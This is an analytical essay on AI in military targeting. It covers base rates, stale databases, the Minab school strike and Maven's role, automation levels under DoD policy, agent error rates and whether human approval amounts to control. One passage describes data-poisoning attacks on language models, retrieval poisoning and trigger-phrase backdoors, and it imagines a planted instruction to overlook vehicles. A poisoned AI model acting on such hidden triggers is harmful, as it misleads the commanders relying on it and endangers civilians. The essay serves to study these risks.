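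Suppose a program scans 100,000 objects, 100 of which are real targets. It detects 95% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of everything else. It produces 95 true alerts and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alerts are right. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 999 by an alert's likelihood ratio of 95 (95% divided by 1%) gives new odds of 95 to 999.

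A wider search makes this worse. If the program scans a million objects and the extra 900,000 include no further targets, it still finds 95 real ones but raises 9,999 false alarms. If the staff instead uses other intelligence to choose 2,000 objects that include all 100 targets, the same program gives 95 true alerts and 19 false ones, so about 83% of its alerts are right. When a supplier quotes a success rate, a buyer most needs to know the mix of objects in the test.

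A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Passing the original 1,094 alerts to another such sensor with the same error rates would leave about 90 real targets and 10 false ones. But suppose the first program mistook fuel trucks for launchers because both are long and have round tanks. A second program that judges vehicles by shape will probably make the same mistake, and most of the 999 false alerts will remain. The staff would do better to check something unrelated to shape, such as whether the vehicle ever visits a filling station.

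People can also do the second check, but at five minutes per alert, one analyst would need about 91 hours to go through all 1,094. A staff with only an hour could raise the program's threshold so that it reports fewer objects, but it would then miss more real targets. The right threshold depends on how the alerts will be used. A list of 1,094 alerts with 95 real targets is useful for deciding where to send drones for a closer look, but bombing every location on it would be disastrous because the other 999 alerts are false.

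### When more information makes a decision worse

Collecting less information isn't necessarily safer, even though all these problems come from misreading it. The American statistician David Blackwell showed why in the early 1950s. Suppose one source is a degraded version of another, so that anyone with the better source could produce the worse one by adding noise or discarding details. Blackwell proved that every decision-maker will then do at least as well on average with the better source, whatever their goals and starting beliefs. He also proved the reverse, that if one source is at least as good for every possible decision-maker, the other must be a degraded version of it.

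On average, a decision-maker who interprets information correctly is never worse off with more of it, because they can ignore whatever doesn't help. An accurate report can still lead to a bad decision in a particular case. The result assumes that reading takes no time or effort, but an hour of extra reading is too long if a launcher is in the open for only twenty minutes.

Blackwell's theorem is a good argument for giving software more data if the software interprets that data correctly. When it doesn't, the extra data can do harm.

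Suppose a commander strikes any vehicle that the software rates as more than 80% likely to be a launcher. With one report the estimate is 9%, so the commander sends another drone. Two copies of the report then arrive, the software treats all three as independent, the estimate jumps to 91%, and the commander strikes. In a hundred such cases, about 91 of the vehicles would not be launchers. The copies added no false statements, but the commander would have done better without them. The error is in the software's model of how the reports are related, and more data of the same kind would only push the estimate higher.

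Old records cause a different error. Suppose 99% of the entries in a target database were correct when analysts wrote them, and each year 3% of the sites change to civilian use. After ten years, only about 73% of the entries are still correct. A system that ignores the date will start with odds of 99 to 1 that a listed site is military, when the right odds are less than 3 to 1. Then a new image arrives that is 20 times more likely if the site is civilian than if it is military. A system that allowed for the date would now put the chance that the site is military at 12%, which would prompt somebody to stop. The system that ignored the date would still put it at 83%.

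A planted report is harder to handle because the enemy controls the likelihood ratio. Suppose staffs have learned that a certain kind of radio message comes from 80% of launcher sites and 8% of other places. The enemy discovers this and starts sending such messages from 60% of its decoys. The likelihood ratio for a launcher over a decoy is then only 80 to 60, or about 1.3. A program that still uses the old ratio of 80 to 8, or 10, will overestimate the probability that a decoy sending these messages is a launcher, as the enemy intends.

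Agreement among sensors doesn't necessarily mean a target is real, because a good decoy imitates several signs at once. An enemy can give a wooden launcher the right shape, a heater and a radio, and three working sensors will then each indicate a real launcher. Evidence that is hard to fake is more useful, such as deep tracks from a heavy vehicle or months of fuel deliveries.

Language models give an enemy new places to plant false information. If a decision support system takes in social media, anyone can write text for it to read. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) added false passages to databases containing millions of texts, then put questions to models that searched those databases. Five passages per question were enough to produce the attackers' chosen answer about 90% of the time. The passages were written to match the question, so the search program picked them ahead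 of genuine ones, and the size of the database offered little protection.

An enemy could also tamper with the text a model learns from. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents could make models of very different sizes produce gibberish when given a trigger phrase. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A hidden instruction to overlook one kind of vehicle would be harder to plant than one to produce gibberish, but also harder to notice.

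### The school in Minab

The most serious known failure in this part of the process involved an old record, and nobody has suggested that an enemy planted false data. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites other counts, with Amnesty International reporting 156 dead and Iranian state media reporting at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

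Satellite images provide the best-established facts about the target. In 2013 the school building and a Revolutionary Guard base were in the same compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The Los Angeles Times dates the completed walls to 2017. The school operated openly, and the newspaper reports that an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

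The rest of the story about the data comes from unnamed officials, who have given several outlets similar accounts. The main US intelligence database for targeting still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. At least one American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and wrote a note about them, but in a system that wasn't connected to that database. So for about seven years, the United States had the information it needed. The progress in sharing intelligence that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe didn't extend to this note.

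A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the missing evidence mattered. Suppose the database entry alone justified odds of 19 to 1, or 95%, that the building was military, and that play markings in a yard are 50 times more likely at a school than at a naval barracks. Those markings alone would have lowered the probability to about 28%, and a separate fence and entrance would have lowered it further. Any person or program that compared the 2018 image with the database entry would have had good reason to hold the strike, so advanced AI was not necessary.

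The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times finding, via Bloomberg, that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old in which the school didn't appear. But images from 2019 should have shown the fence and the football pitch. Perhaps the images were older, or perhaps nobody recognised what was in them. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports another reason for the strike. The United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that US forces were acting on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and hadn't properly verified it. Both accounts could be true if planners had an old entry for the building and a new tip about who was inside.

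The role of AI is less certain than that of the old record. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that planners entered the site into Maven with its outdated classification, and that the site emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven helped cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours in earlier wars to several minutes. The officials also said that some staff at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this.

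A Palantir spokesperson said that the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence of a fault in the software. This is compatible with what the officials said, because software can meet its contract while its users believe it does more. Nothing public suggests that Maven misread an image or invented the military classification. A program that ranks Revolutionary Guard naval sites highly, as planners wanted, will also rank a school highly if the database lists it as one of those sites.

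The Los Angeles Times, The Free Press Journal and, later, The Straits Times reported that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, but all three reports come from the same Bloomberg investigation. By the reasoning that applies to the launcher reports, they should count as one report.

CNN's reporting, summarised by Straight Arrow News, puts more of the blame on commanders. Three sources told the network that the Pentagon's targeting systems had marked some Iranian target records as out of date and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved strikes on some of those targets anyway. Two of them said commanders did so for speed and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. If that is right, the missing warning was only part of the problem. The older intelligence came from two databases, MIDB and its eventual replacement, MARS, which uses AI. An entry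 that appears in both may well have a single origin, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that the entry is correct.

The people who might have caught the error also had too little time and too few colleagues. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one after Hegseth's cuts, and no one from such a team reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts.

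The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission considered the school building the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base. The White House dismissed the body behind the mission, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The mission's report isn't legally binding.

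The Pentagon began its own inquiry in March, and officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. The House and Senate have both drafted provisions that could force its release. In late November, after the elections, the report was still secret, according to Wattan News Agency's *أسرار حرب إيران.. ماذا يخفي البنتاغون عن العالم؟*, an Arabic summary of an article in The Atlantic. Until the Pentagon publishes it, outsiders can't check what Maven showed its users or whether the school's record carried a warning.

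Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and they have already caught some, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. In its revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, the Pentagon foresees using AI to corroborate data by comparing it across several platforms, according to a Bloomberg story that NDTV carried in June. This comparison won't help if the platforms all inherited the same old record. Several targeting experts have suggested a simpler method, which is to check each target automatically against public maps.

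Because of base rates, a check like that would produce a much smaller share of false flags than a search for launchers. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes five schools or hospitals wrongly listed as military, and the check has the same error rates as before. It would flag nearly all five, along with about ten genuine military sites. Two-thirds of the flags would be wrong, but an analyst could review each false alarm in only a few minutes with a recent photograph. Somebody would still need the authority to take a flagged site off the list, and according to CNN, commanders that day were approving flagged records to save time.

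## From recommending an action to taking it

Removing a wrongly listed school from a target list requires a correct judgement and someone with the authority to act on it. Software that changes the list or attacks the targets on it by itself also needs that authority, along with several things that software which only gives advice does not need.

### What a system needs in order to act

Suppose an AI agent has found the missile launcher under the bridge and recommends an attack. To carry out the attack on its own, it needs delegated authority, meaning that a commander has decided in advance what it may do, where, for how long and against which targets. A commander might let it redirect two drones anywhere in a valley until dawn but not let it use artillery. The agent also needs the means to act, such as a login to the drone schedule or a link to the artillery's computers.

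The agent then needs a plan with many steps. "Attack the launcher with rockets" leaves open who clears aircraft from the rockets' path, what to do if the nearest battery has run out of ammunition, and whether to wait until a bus has crossed the bridge. A human staff settles these questions by phone as they come up, but the agent has to settle them itself, in a sensible order, and change the plan when a step fails.

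An AI system that acts on its own needs feedback on what its actions have done. Without fresh images, it can't distinguish a destroyed launcher from a burning decoy. It might fire again at wreckage while rescuers are there, or remove a working launcher from its target list. In war, such feedback often comes late or not at all, because smoke covers the site or the enemy has shot down the drone.

The agent also needs a rule for when to stop or ask, because the launcher may drive into a village, or the search may go on so long that the commander's reasons for it no longer hold. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) already sets such a rule for weapons. They must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or get further instructions from their operator. That works when the weapon can detect that it has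 left its limits. Checking a clock or a position is easy, but noticing that a convoy is now carrying prisoners is much harder.

A commander can authorize a system to act by signing an order, and connecting it to weapons is ordinary engineering. Reliable feedback and a reliable rule for when to stop probably take much longer to build and test, so a system can be authorized and armed long before it is fit to act on its own.

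### Ten levels of automation

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for dividing work between a person and a computer. It appeared in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater robots, and researchers still use it. The table paraphrases the shorter version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000.

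| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then carries it out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
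| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The 2000 paper, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, argued that one automation rating per system isn't enough, because a system can be automated to different levels in gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A cruise missile flies itself to a target that people chose, so it rates high on action and low on decision. A program that picks targets for a soldier who aims by hand is the reverse. It has far more influence over who gets killed, though someone who considered only whether a machine pulls the trigger would worry more about the missile.

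Parasuraman and his colleagues were more cautious about automating decisions than information gathering and analysis, at least where mistakes have serious consequences and the automation is imperfect. Their advice is sensible, but these stages affect each other. In Minab, people approved the strike, but an old database entry had largely determined what they were approving.

To see what the levels change, suppose a program rates a vehicle as 80% likely to be a launcher and recommends a rocket strike. The information gathering and analysis are the same in all four arrangements below.

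| Arrangement | Level | What the officer does | If the officer is busy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 4 | Reads the recommendation and, if convinced, orders the strike through the usual channels | No strike |
| Approval | 5 | Presses a button, after which the software sends the fire order | No strike |
| Veto | 6 | Has 60 seconds to cancel | The rockets launch |
| No review | 7 or higher | Learns of the strike afterwards, if at all | The rockets launch |

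An officer who must approve an action is in the loop, one who can veto it is on the loop, and one who does not review it is out of the loop. The recommendation has a one-in-five chance of being wrong in every row, but an officer's inattention leads to a missed launcher in the first two rows and possibly a wrongful strike in the others.

Suppose 40 such recommendations arrive in an hour and the officer can examine only 25. If strikes need approval, the other 15 wait and some launchers escape. If strikes go ahead unless vetoed, all 15 go ahead unexamined, and about three hit something other than a launcher. A commander might still choose the veto system if each launcher that escapes will fire at a city.

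Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directs the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. If operators had 60 seconds to veto each one, about 17 veto windows would be open at any moment.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The main distinction in American policy falls between levels 5 and 6. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

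Under the directive, a weapon whose operator can veto its fire is still autonomous, because it fires if nobody intervenes. The directive calls such a weapon "operator-supervised". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, supervised weapons with a human on the loop, and lethal autonomous weapons with a human out of the loop. This is a convenient guide, but it separates supervised weapons from autonomous ones, while the directive counts them as a kind of autonomous weapon.

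A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. A missile that an officer sends against one column of launchers is semi-autonomous even if it chooses which vehicle to hit. If the officer sends it to find and destroy any launcher of that type in the valley, it is autonomous.

Suppose a system picks one launcher out of 2,000 vehicles, chooses the rockets and asks an officer to approve. On the most natural reading of the directive, this system is semi-autonomous because the officer's approval counts as selecting the target, even though in ordinary speech the software chose it. The directive allows a semi-autonomous system to identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention, rank the selected ones and time the shot, provided that "operator control is retained" over the decision to select them. Operators must have training and displays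 they can understand, but the directive sets no minimum for how long the officer must look, so a three-second tap on the screen leads to the same classification as twenty minutes of study.

The two definitions can overlap, because a weapon is autonomous if it *can* attack without an operator but semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to attack only what an operator selects. The Army's fire-order software, whose approval step designers could remove, arguably fits both definitions when someone connects it to a program that picks targets. The directive partly addresses this problem by requiring senior officials to approve most weapons that have an autonomous mode, including older weapons modified to work autonomously. People could still disagree about how to treat a capability that exists in the code but that nobody intends to use.

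Under the directive, an operator has to be a person. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the current version drops the word "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon, but defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". So if one AI agent checks and approves targets that another proposes, no operator has selected them, however careful the check.

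The term "weapon system" may leave a larger gap, because the directive doesn't cover autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems. A lawyer could argue that Maven falls outside the directive because it doesn't fire anything, even if it chose every target for a rocket battery connected to it. Another could reply that the software, the link and the battery together form one weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary gives that reply some support, because it defines the term to include a weapon's related equipment.

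Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want to settle the matter in the second lawyer's favour. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, they propose that the definition cover any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. Their case is strong because the existing definition already depends on what a system does, not on whether it flies. They also want the United States to adopt autonomy faster, so their proposal isn't an attempt to slow it down.

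But they extend the rule to any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". This much broader category could include a program that schedules fuel trucks for bombers, and officials who had to review every such program would have less time for the ones that choose targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

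These categories determine which rules apply. American policy prohibits none of them, although the Congressional Research Service notes that many news reports have wrongly described a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. All weapons covered by the directive must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the government has said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. A person can exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon, without choosing the vehicle it later hits. An official could therefore truthfully say that a human decided to use force even if that person's last decision came an hour before the strike.

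The wording may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 definitions are probably still in force.

### Aegis and Patriot

Aegis defends American warships, and Patriot defends troops and bases on land. Their automatic modes have worked at level 6 for decades. The crew sets in advance which combinations of speed, height and heading the system should treat as a threat. The system then fires at anything that matches, while the crew watches and can stop it.

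The main reason to let a system act without waiting for approval is time. An anti-ship missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on radar 27 kilometres away will arrive in 90 seconds. If there are eight of them, a crew that approves each shot will probably be too late for some. The 2023 directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from the senior review that most other autonomous weapons need, provided they defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks and target equipment rather than people.

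The job is also much easier to automate than the search for a launcher. Very few civilian objects fly at a warship at that speed, so a large share of what the system detects is a real threat. The system defends a known place, the task takes a minute or two, and an interceptor that misses usually explodes in an empty sky. A launcher on a road looks like many other trucks, may be hundreds of kilometres from the guns, and may be parked next to a house.

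Even narrow automation can fail when conditions change. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Iraq fired few ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew thousands of missions through the same airspace. So real threats made up a far smaller share of the objects on the radar than in the missile attacks that the automatic mode was designed for.

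### Why long tasks fail

Patriot's automatic mode has to get a handful of steps right, but an AI agent hunting a launcher might take 100, including searching the archive, requesting drone passes and reserving airspace. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes no errors is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The same arithmetic explains the drop over 13 planning steps, where 97% accuracy per step left about two plans in three without errors.

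If the agent or a second program finds and corrects half of the agent's errors, the chance of finishing without an uncorrected error rises to 61%, and correcting nine out of ten raises it to 90%. People stay reliable over long projects in much the same way, by rereading a message before sending it or noticing that the fuel figures don't add up.

The 37% figure assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often aren't. Suppose an agent works perfectly in nine missions out of ten, but in the tenth it misunderstands the order and gets 10% of its steps wrong. It still gets 99% of steps right overall, but about 90% of its missions contain no errors, rather than 37%. However, if an army runs the same agent in fifty headquarters, all fifty copies may misunderstand the same order in the same way at the same time.

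Not every failed mission is dangerous. The staff loses some time if the agent gets stuck and asks for help, but an agent that confuses two bridges and carries on may destroy the wrong one. A commander needs to know how many failures are of each kind. A good stopping rule prevents some of the dangerous ones by making the agent stop and ask for help.

A person who is asked for approval just before the rockets launch can catch only the errors that are still visible. If the agent misreads the date on a report at step 12, it may write in the nomination at step 95 that recent reporting confirms the site. An officer would have to go back through 83 steps to find the mistake.

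The best-known measurements of AI agents on long tasks come from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to do each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the 50% time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

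The horizon is much shorter if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, METR's first estimates in late 2025 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. If so, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% one, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The measured 27 minutes suggests that the model failed a fair number of short tasks, as well as failing more often on longer ones.

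Ord's rule still gives a rough estimate of the task lengths a model could handle at higher success rates. A model that succeeds 50% of the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes. If real models fall below the rule, as Opus 4.5 did, 14 minutes would be an overestimate. An 80% success rate can be very useful for drafting a supply plan that an officer will check. Few commanders would accept it for an agent that fires weapons, unless nearly all the failures were harmless.

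METR warns against reading too much into these numbers. It considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its current collection has too few tasks that long, and in June it described its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. Its estimate of Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ranged from under two hours to over twenty. A time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can safely run without supervision. The tasks are mostly in software, a computer can score them automatically, and usually nobody is trying to make the model fail. A model could do much worse than its horizon suggests when an enemy is jamming its links and planting decoys, or much better on a routine military task with good checks, so a defence ministry would have to measure performance on the task it cares about.

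### How far practice has moved

American forces have probably gone furthest in automating actions that send information rather than fire weapons. In March 2026, Whitworth said Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June. Tom's Hardware reported him as saying that no human would take part in preparing or distributing that particular product, and that the agency wanted to use the method for everything, not just targeting. He was describing a plan, so his remarks don't show whether the products arrived on time or were any good.

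Sending such a product is an autonomous action, even though it involves no use of force. It is easier to correct than a strike, provided that someone notices the mistake before acting on it. But a commander who approves a target based on such a product may be the first person to examine the evidence. In the older process, several analysts would have examined it first.

The Pentagon's network of AI agents would automate more of the work between a report and a strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 listed an "Agent Network" among its priority projects. Tom's Hardware describes the project as meant for AI-driven execution of the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The Pentagon described the tools more modestly when it announced on 25 June that it would field them. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that commanders would get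 better information sooner and that "human judgment" would stay "at the center of every targeting decision", according to NDTV.

Tucker (2026) reported on the tool three days later in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish-language copy of a Bloomberg story, adds that the system would scan intelligence continuously and offer commanders options, but would not select or attack targets autonomously. If that is accurate, the network would rate very high on gathering and analysis, and about 3 or 4 on decisions. The main difference from earlier decision support systems would be that the agents look for targets before anybody asks.

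The Pentagon hasn't released its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026. According to NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter reportedly also says that US forces may need to adopt completely autonomous systems because of the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI.

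"Initiates actions" could mean several things. An AI system that starts a target nomination and sends it to an officer for approval has initiated an action at level 5, and the weapon used could still be semi-autonomous. If the system starts the attack itself and the officer can cancel it, the system is at level 6 and the weapon is autonomous under the directive. "Monitoring" is also vague because it doesn't necessarily include the power to stop an action. The contrast with present "human in the loop" systems suggests that the doctrine refers to level 6 or higher, but the published quotations don't confirm this.

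The chapter is a forecast and doesn't authorise any particular weapon. The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them, and holds commanders responsible for what happens in their area, whatever tools they use. Still, officers and companies plan around doctrine. A company that expects the Pentagon to want AI-initiated attacks in five years has a reason to make the approval step easy to remove.

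The planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, is weaker evidence of a move towards machine decisions than its name suggests. Its stated mission is mostly to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-year project to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. The memo, dated 30 November, calls for the Pentagon to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to reach its first operational capability by 1 October 2027.

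The command doesn't exist yet. Vincent reports that creating it requires legislation. But according to the National Law Review, the president can establish it under existing law, although the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need an act of Congress. If Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary can delegate the authorities he already has, according to the memo. So the project will probably go ahead in some form, but perhaps with less power than Hegseth described.

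Unmanned drones also aren't necessarily autonomous. Bondar and Mande report that one small Ukrainian or Russian attack drone typically needs three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. At that rate, a thousand drones in the air at once would need 3,000 to 6,000 people. A command meant to field large numbers of drones will therefore want software that lets one person direct many of them, and it may eventually want drones that can finish an attack after losing their radio link. The Army's plan for its part in the project already lists "autonomous fires" among the things it wants to field faster by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review, but the phrase could cover anything from self-loading launchers to weapons that choose targets.

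Evidence from the war in Ukraine is ambiguous. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone that handles the whole task by itself, from navigation to choosing how to strike, and that Russia's V2U has come closest. Later in the same paper, they say that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, perhaps using "autonomous" more loosely. Their more specific claim, that functions such as target recognition and navigation assistance are routine in Ukraine, is easier to accept. These functions automate some steps, but people still make the main decisions.

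American officials say that people still make every such decision. In June a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a story that NDTV carried, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Taken literally, this is stricter than the department's written policy, which permits autonomous weapons and doesn't require a person to approve each strike. It is also hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot, unless the official didn't count those older, rule-based systems as AI. The statement also doesn't define which operational decisions are critical. If choosing which 50 of 2,000 vehicles an officer sees isn't one of them, the statement already allows software to make that choice alone.

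The statement describes present practice, which not all officials expect to last. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Florida that he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). He said people must first be confident that AI will use violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

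## Whether people can control decisions they cannot check

Until commanders have that confidence, American officials rely on a person to approve each strike. Critics object that an officer who approves recommendations without being able to check them isn't controlling anything. Their argument has three premises:

1. Approving a decision gives a person control over it only if the approval is informed.
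2. An approval is informed only if the person has examined the grounds for the decision.
3. AI systems draw on more material than a person can examine in the time available.

If all three are true, approving such a system's recommendations doesn't amount to controlling them. People might still have control in other ways, such as by limiting where the system can act.

Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that holds hearings but can't write laws, hosted the hearing. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses,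 from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None of them represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was a better source on the critics' reasoning than on how long officers spend on a recommendation or how many they reject.

### When approval counts as control

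The first premise, that people cannot control decisions they cannot check, is hard to dispute. An officer who rejects every tenth recommendation without reading it changes which targets the army strikes but, on average, not the share of them that are mistakes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have the power to change it. Without both, they write, oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

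Generals arguably control many things they never examine. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that a person can have control at one level and lack it at another. By that definition, a general who wants the enemy's launchers to stop firing on a city is in control if the firing reliably stops, no matter who or what chose the individual targets.

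But in that case the general's control comes from the system's reliability, and approving its decisions without reading them adds nothing to that control. The general could also control the campaign while the army keeps hitting the wrong houses. Success in the campaign as a whole isn't enough, because the law of armed conflict requires precautions in each attack.

The second premise is too strong. Long before Maven, commanders who approved airstrikes relied on the work of analysts, weapons specialists and lawyers. If informed approval required commanders to examine all the grounds for a strike themselves, hardly any general would ever have controlled one.

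A better version would require the person either to examine the grounds for a decision or to have good reason to trust whoever, or whatever, did. A commander can question an analyst, knows the analyst's record, and knows that a colleague has looked at the work. With software, the commander has to rely mostly on test results from conditions like the present ones. The Air Force's overconfident target-recognition program shows how badly trust can go wrong when conditions change.

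An officer doesn't need to see all the data the software processed. To approve a strike on a launcher, the officer may only need to know what the object looks like, when someone last saw it, and who lives nearby. A good display would put these facts first because they could change the decision.

The software selects what goes on the display, and nobody can review what it left out. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a 2022 estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. At that rate, keeping up with this one company's images would take about 31,000 analysts. An officer can reject a false target that the software proposes, but has no practical way to notice a launcher it missed or an old photograph it never retrieved that would have shown a building was not a target.

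### Seventy-two seconds

The time people have to check each recommendation depends partly on how many the system makes and how many people review them. Maven can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, and Admiral Whitworth gave the same figure for its recommendations. The best-known targeting team that uses it has about 20 people. Together they have about 1,200 minutes of working time in an hour, which would allow about 72 seconds for each of 1,000 recommendations.

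The two figures come from different settings, so the result only illustrates the scale of the problem. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps demonstrated the team of roughly 20 in a series of exercises, but that Army leaders only hoped units would make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. No public evidence shows 20 people handling 1,000 recommendations in an hour. If they did, 72 seconds per recommendation would be a generous estimate, because it allows no time for breaks or discussion. If two people had to look at each recommendation, they would get 36 seconds each.

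The war with Iran was slower than that. US forces hit 1,000 or more targets on the first day, or about 42 an hour. Twenty people working around the clock could have spent nearly 29 minutes on each. The number of reviewers isn't public, staffs may have prepared many of the targets beforehand, and the software probably proposed more targets than the forces struck. Even so, the calculation suggests that a headquarters with enough reviewers can give them a reasonable amount of time during an intense air campaign. The third premise is therefore true of only some headquarters, depending on how many people they have and how fast their commanders want to go.

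Software can also give people more time for analysis. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer in March 2026 that before such tools, analysts spent about 97% of their time collecting data and "like 3 percent" analysing it. At that rate, an analyst would spend 18 minutes of a ten-hour shift on analysis. If software cut data collection to half the shift, the analyst would have five hours, almost 17 times as much.

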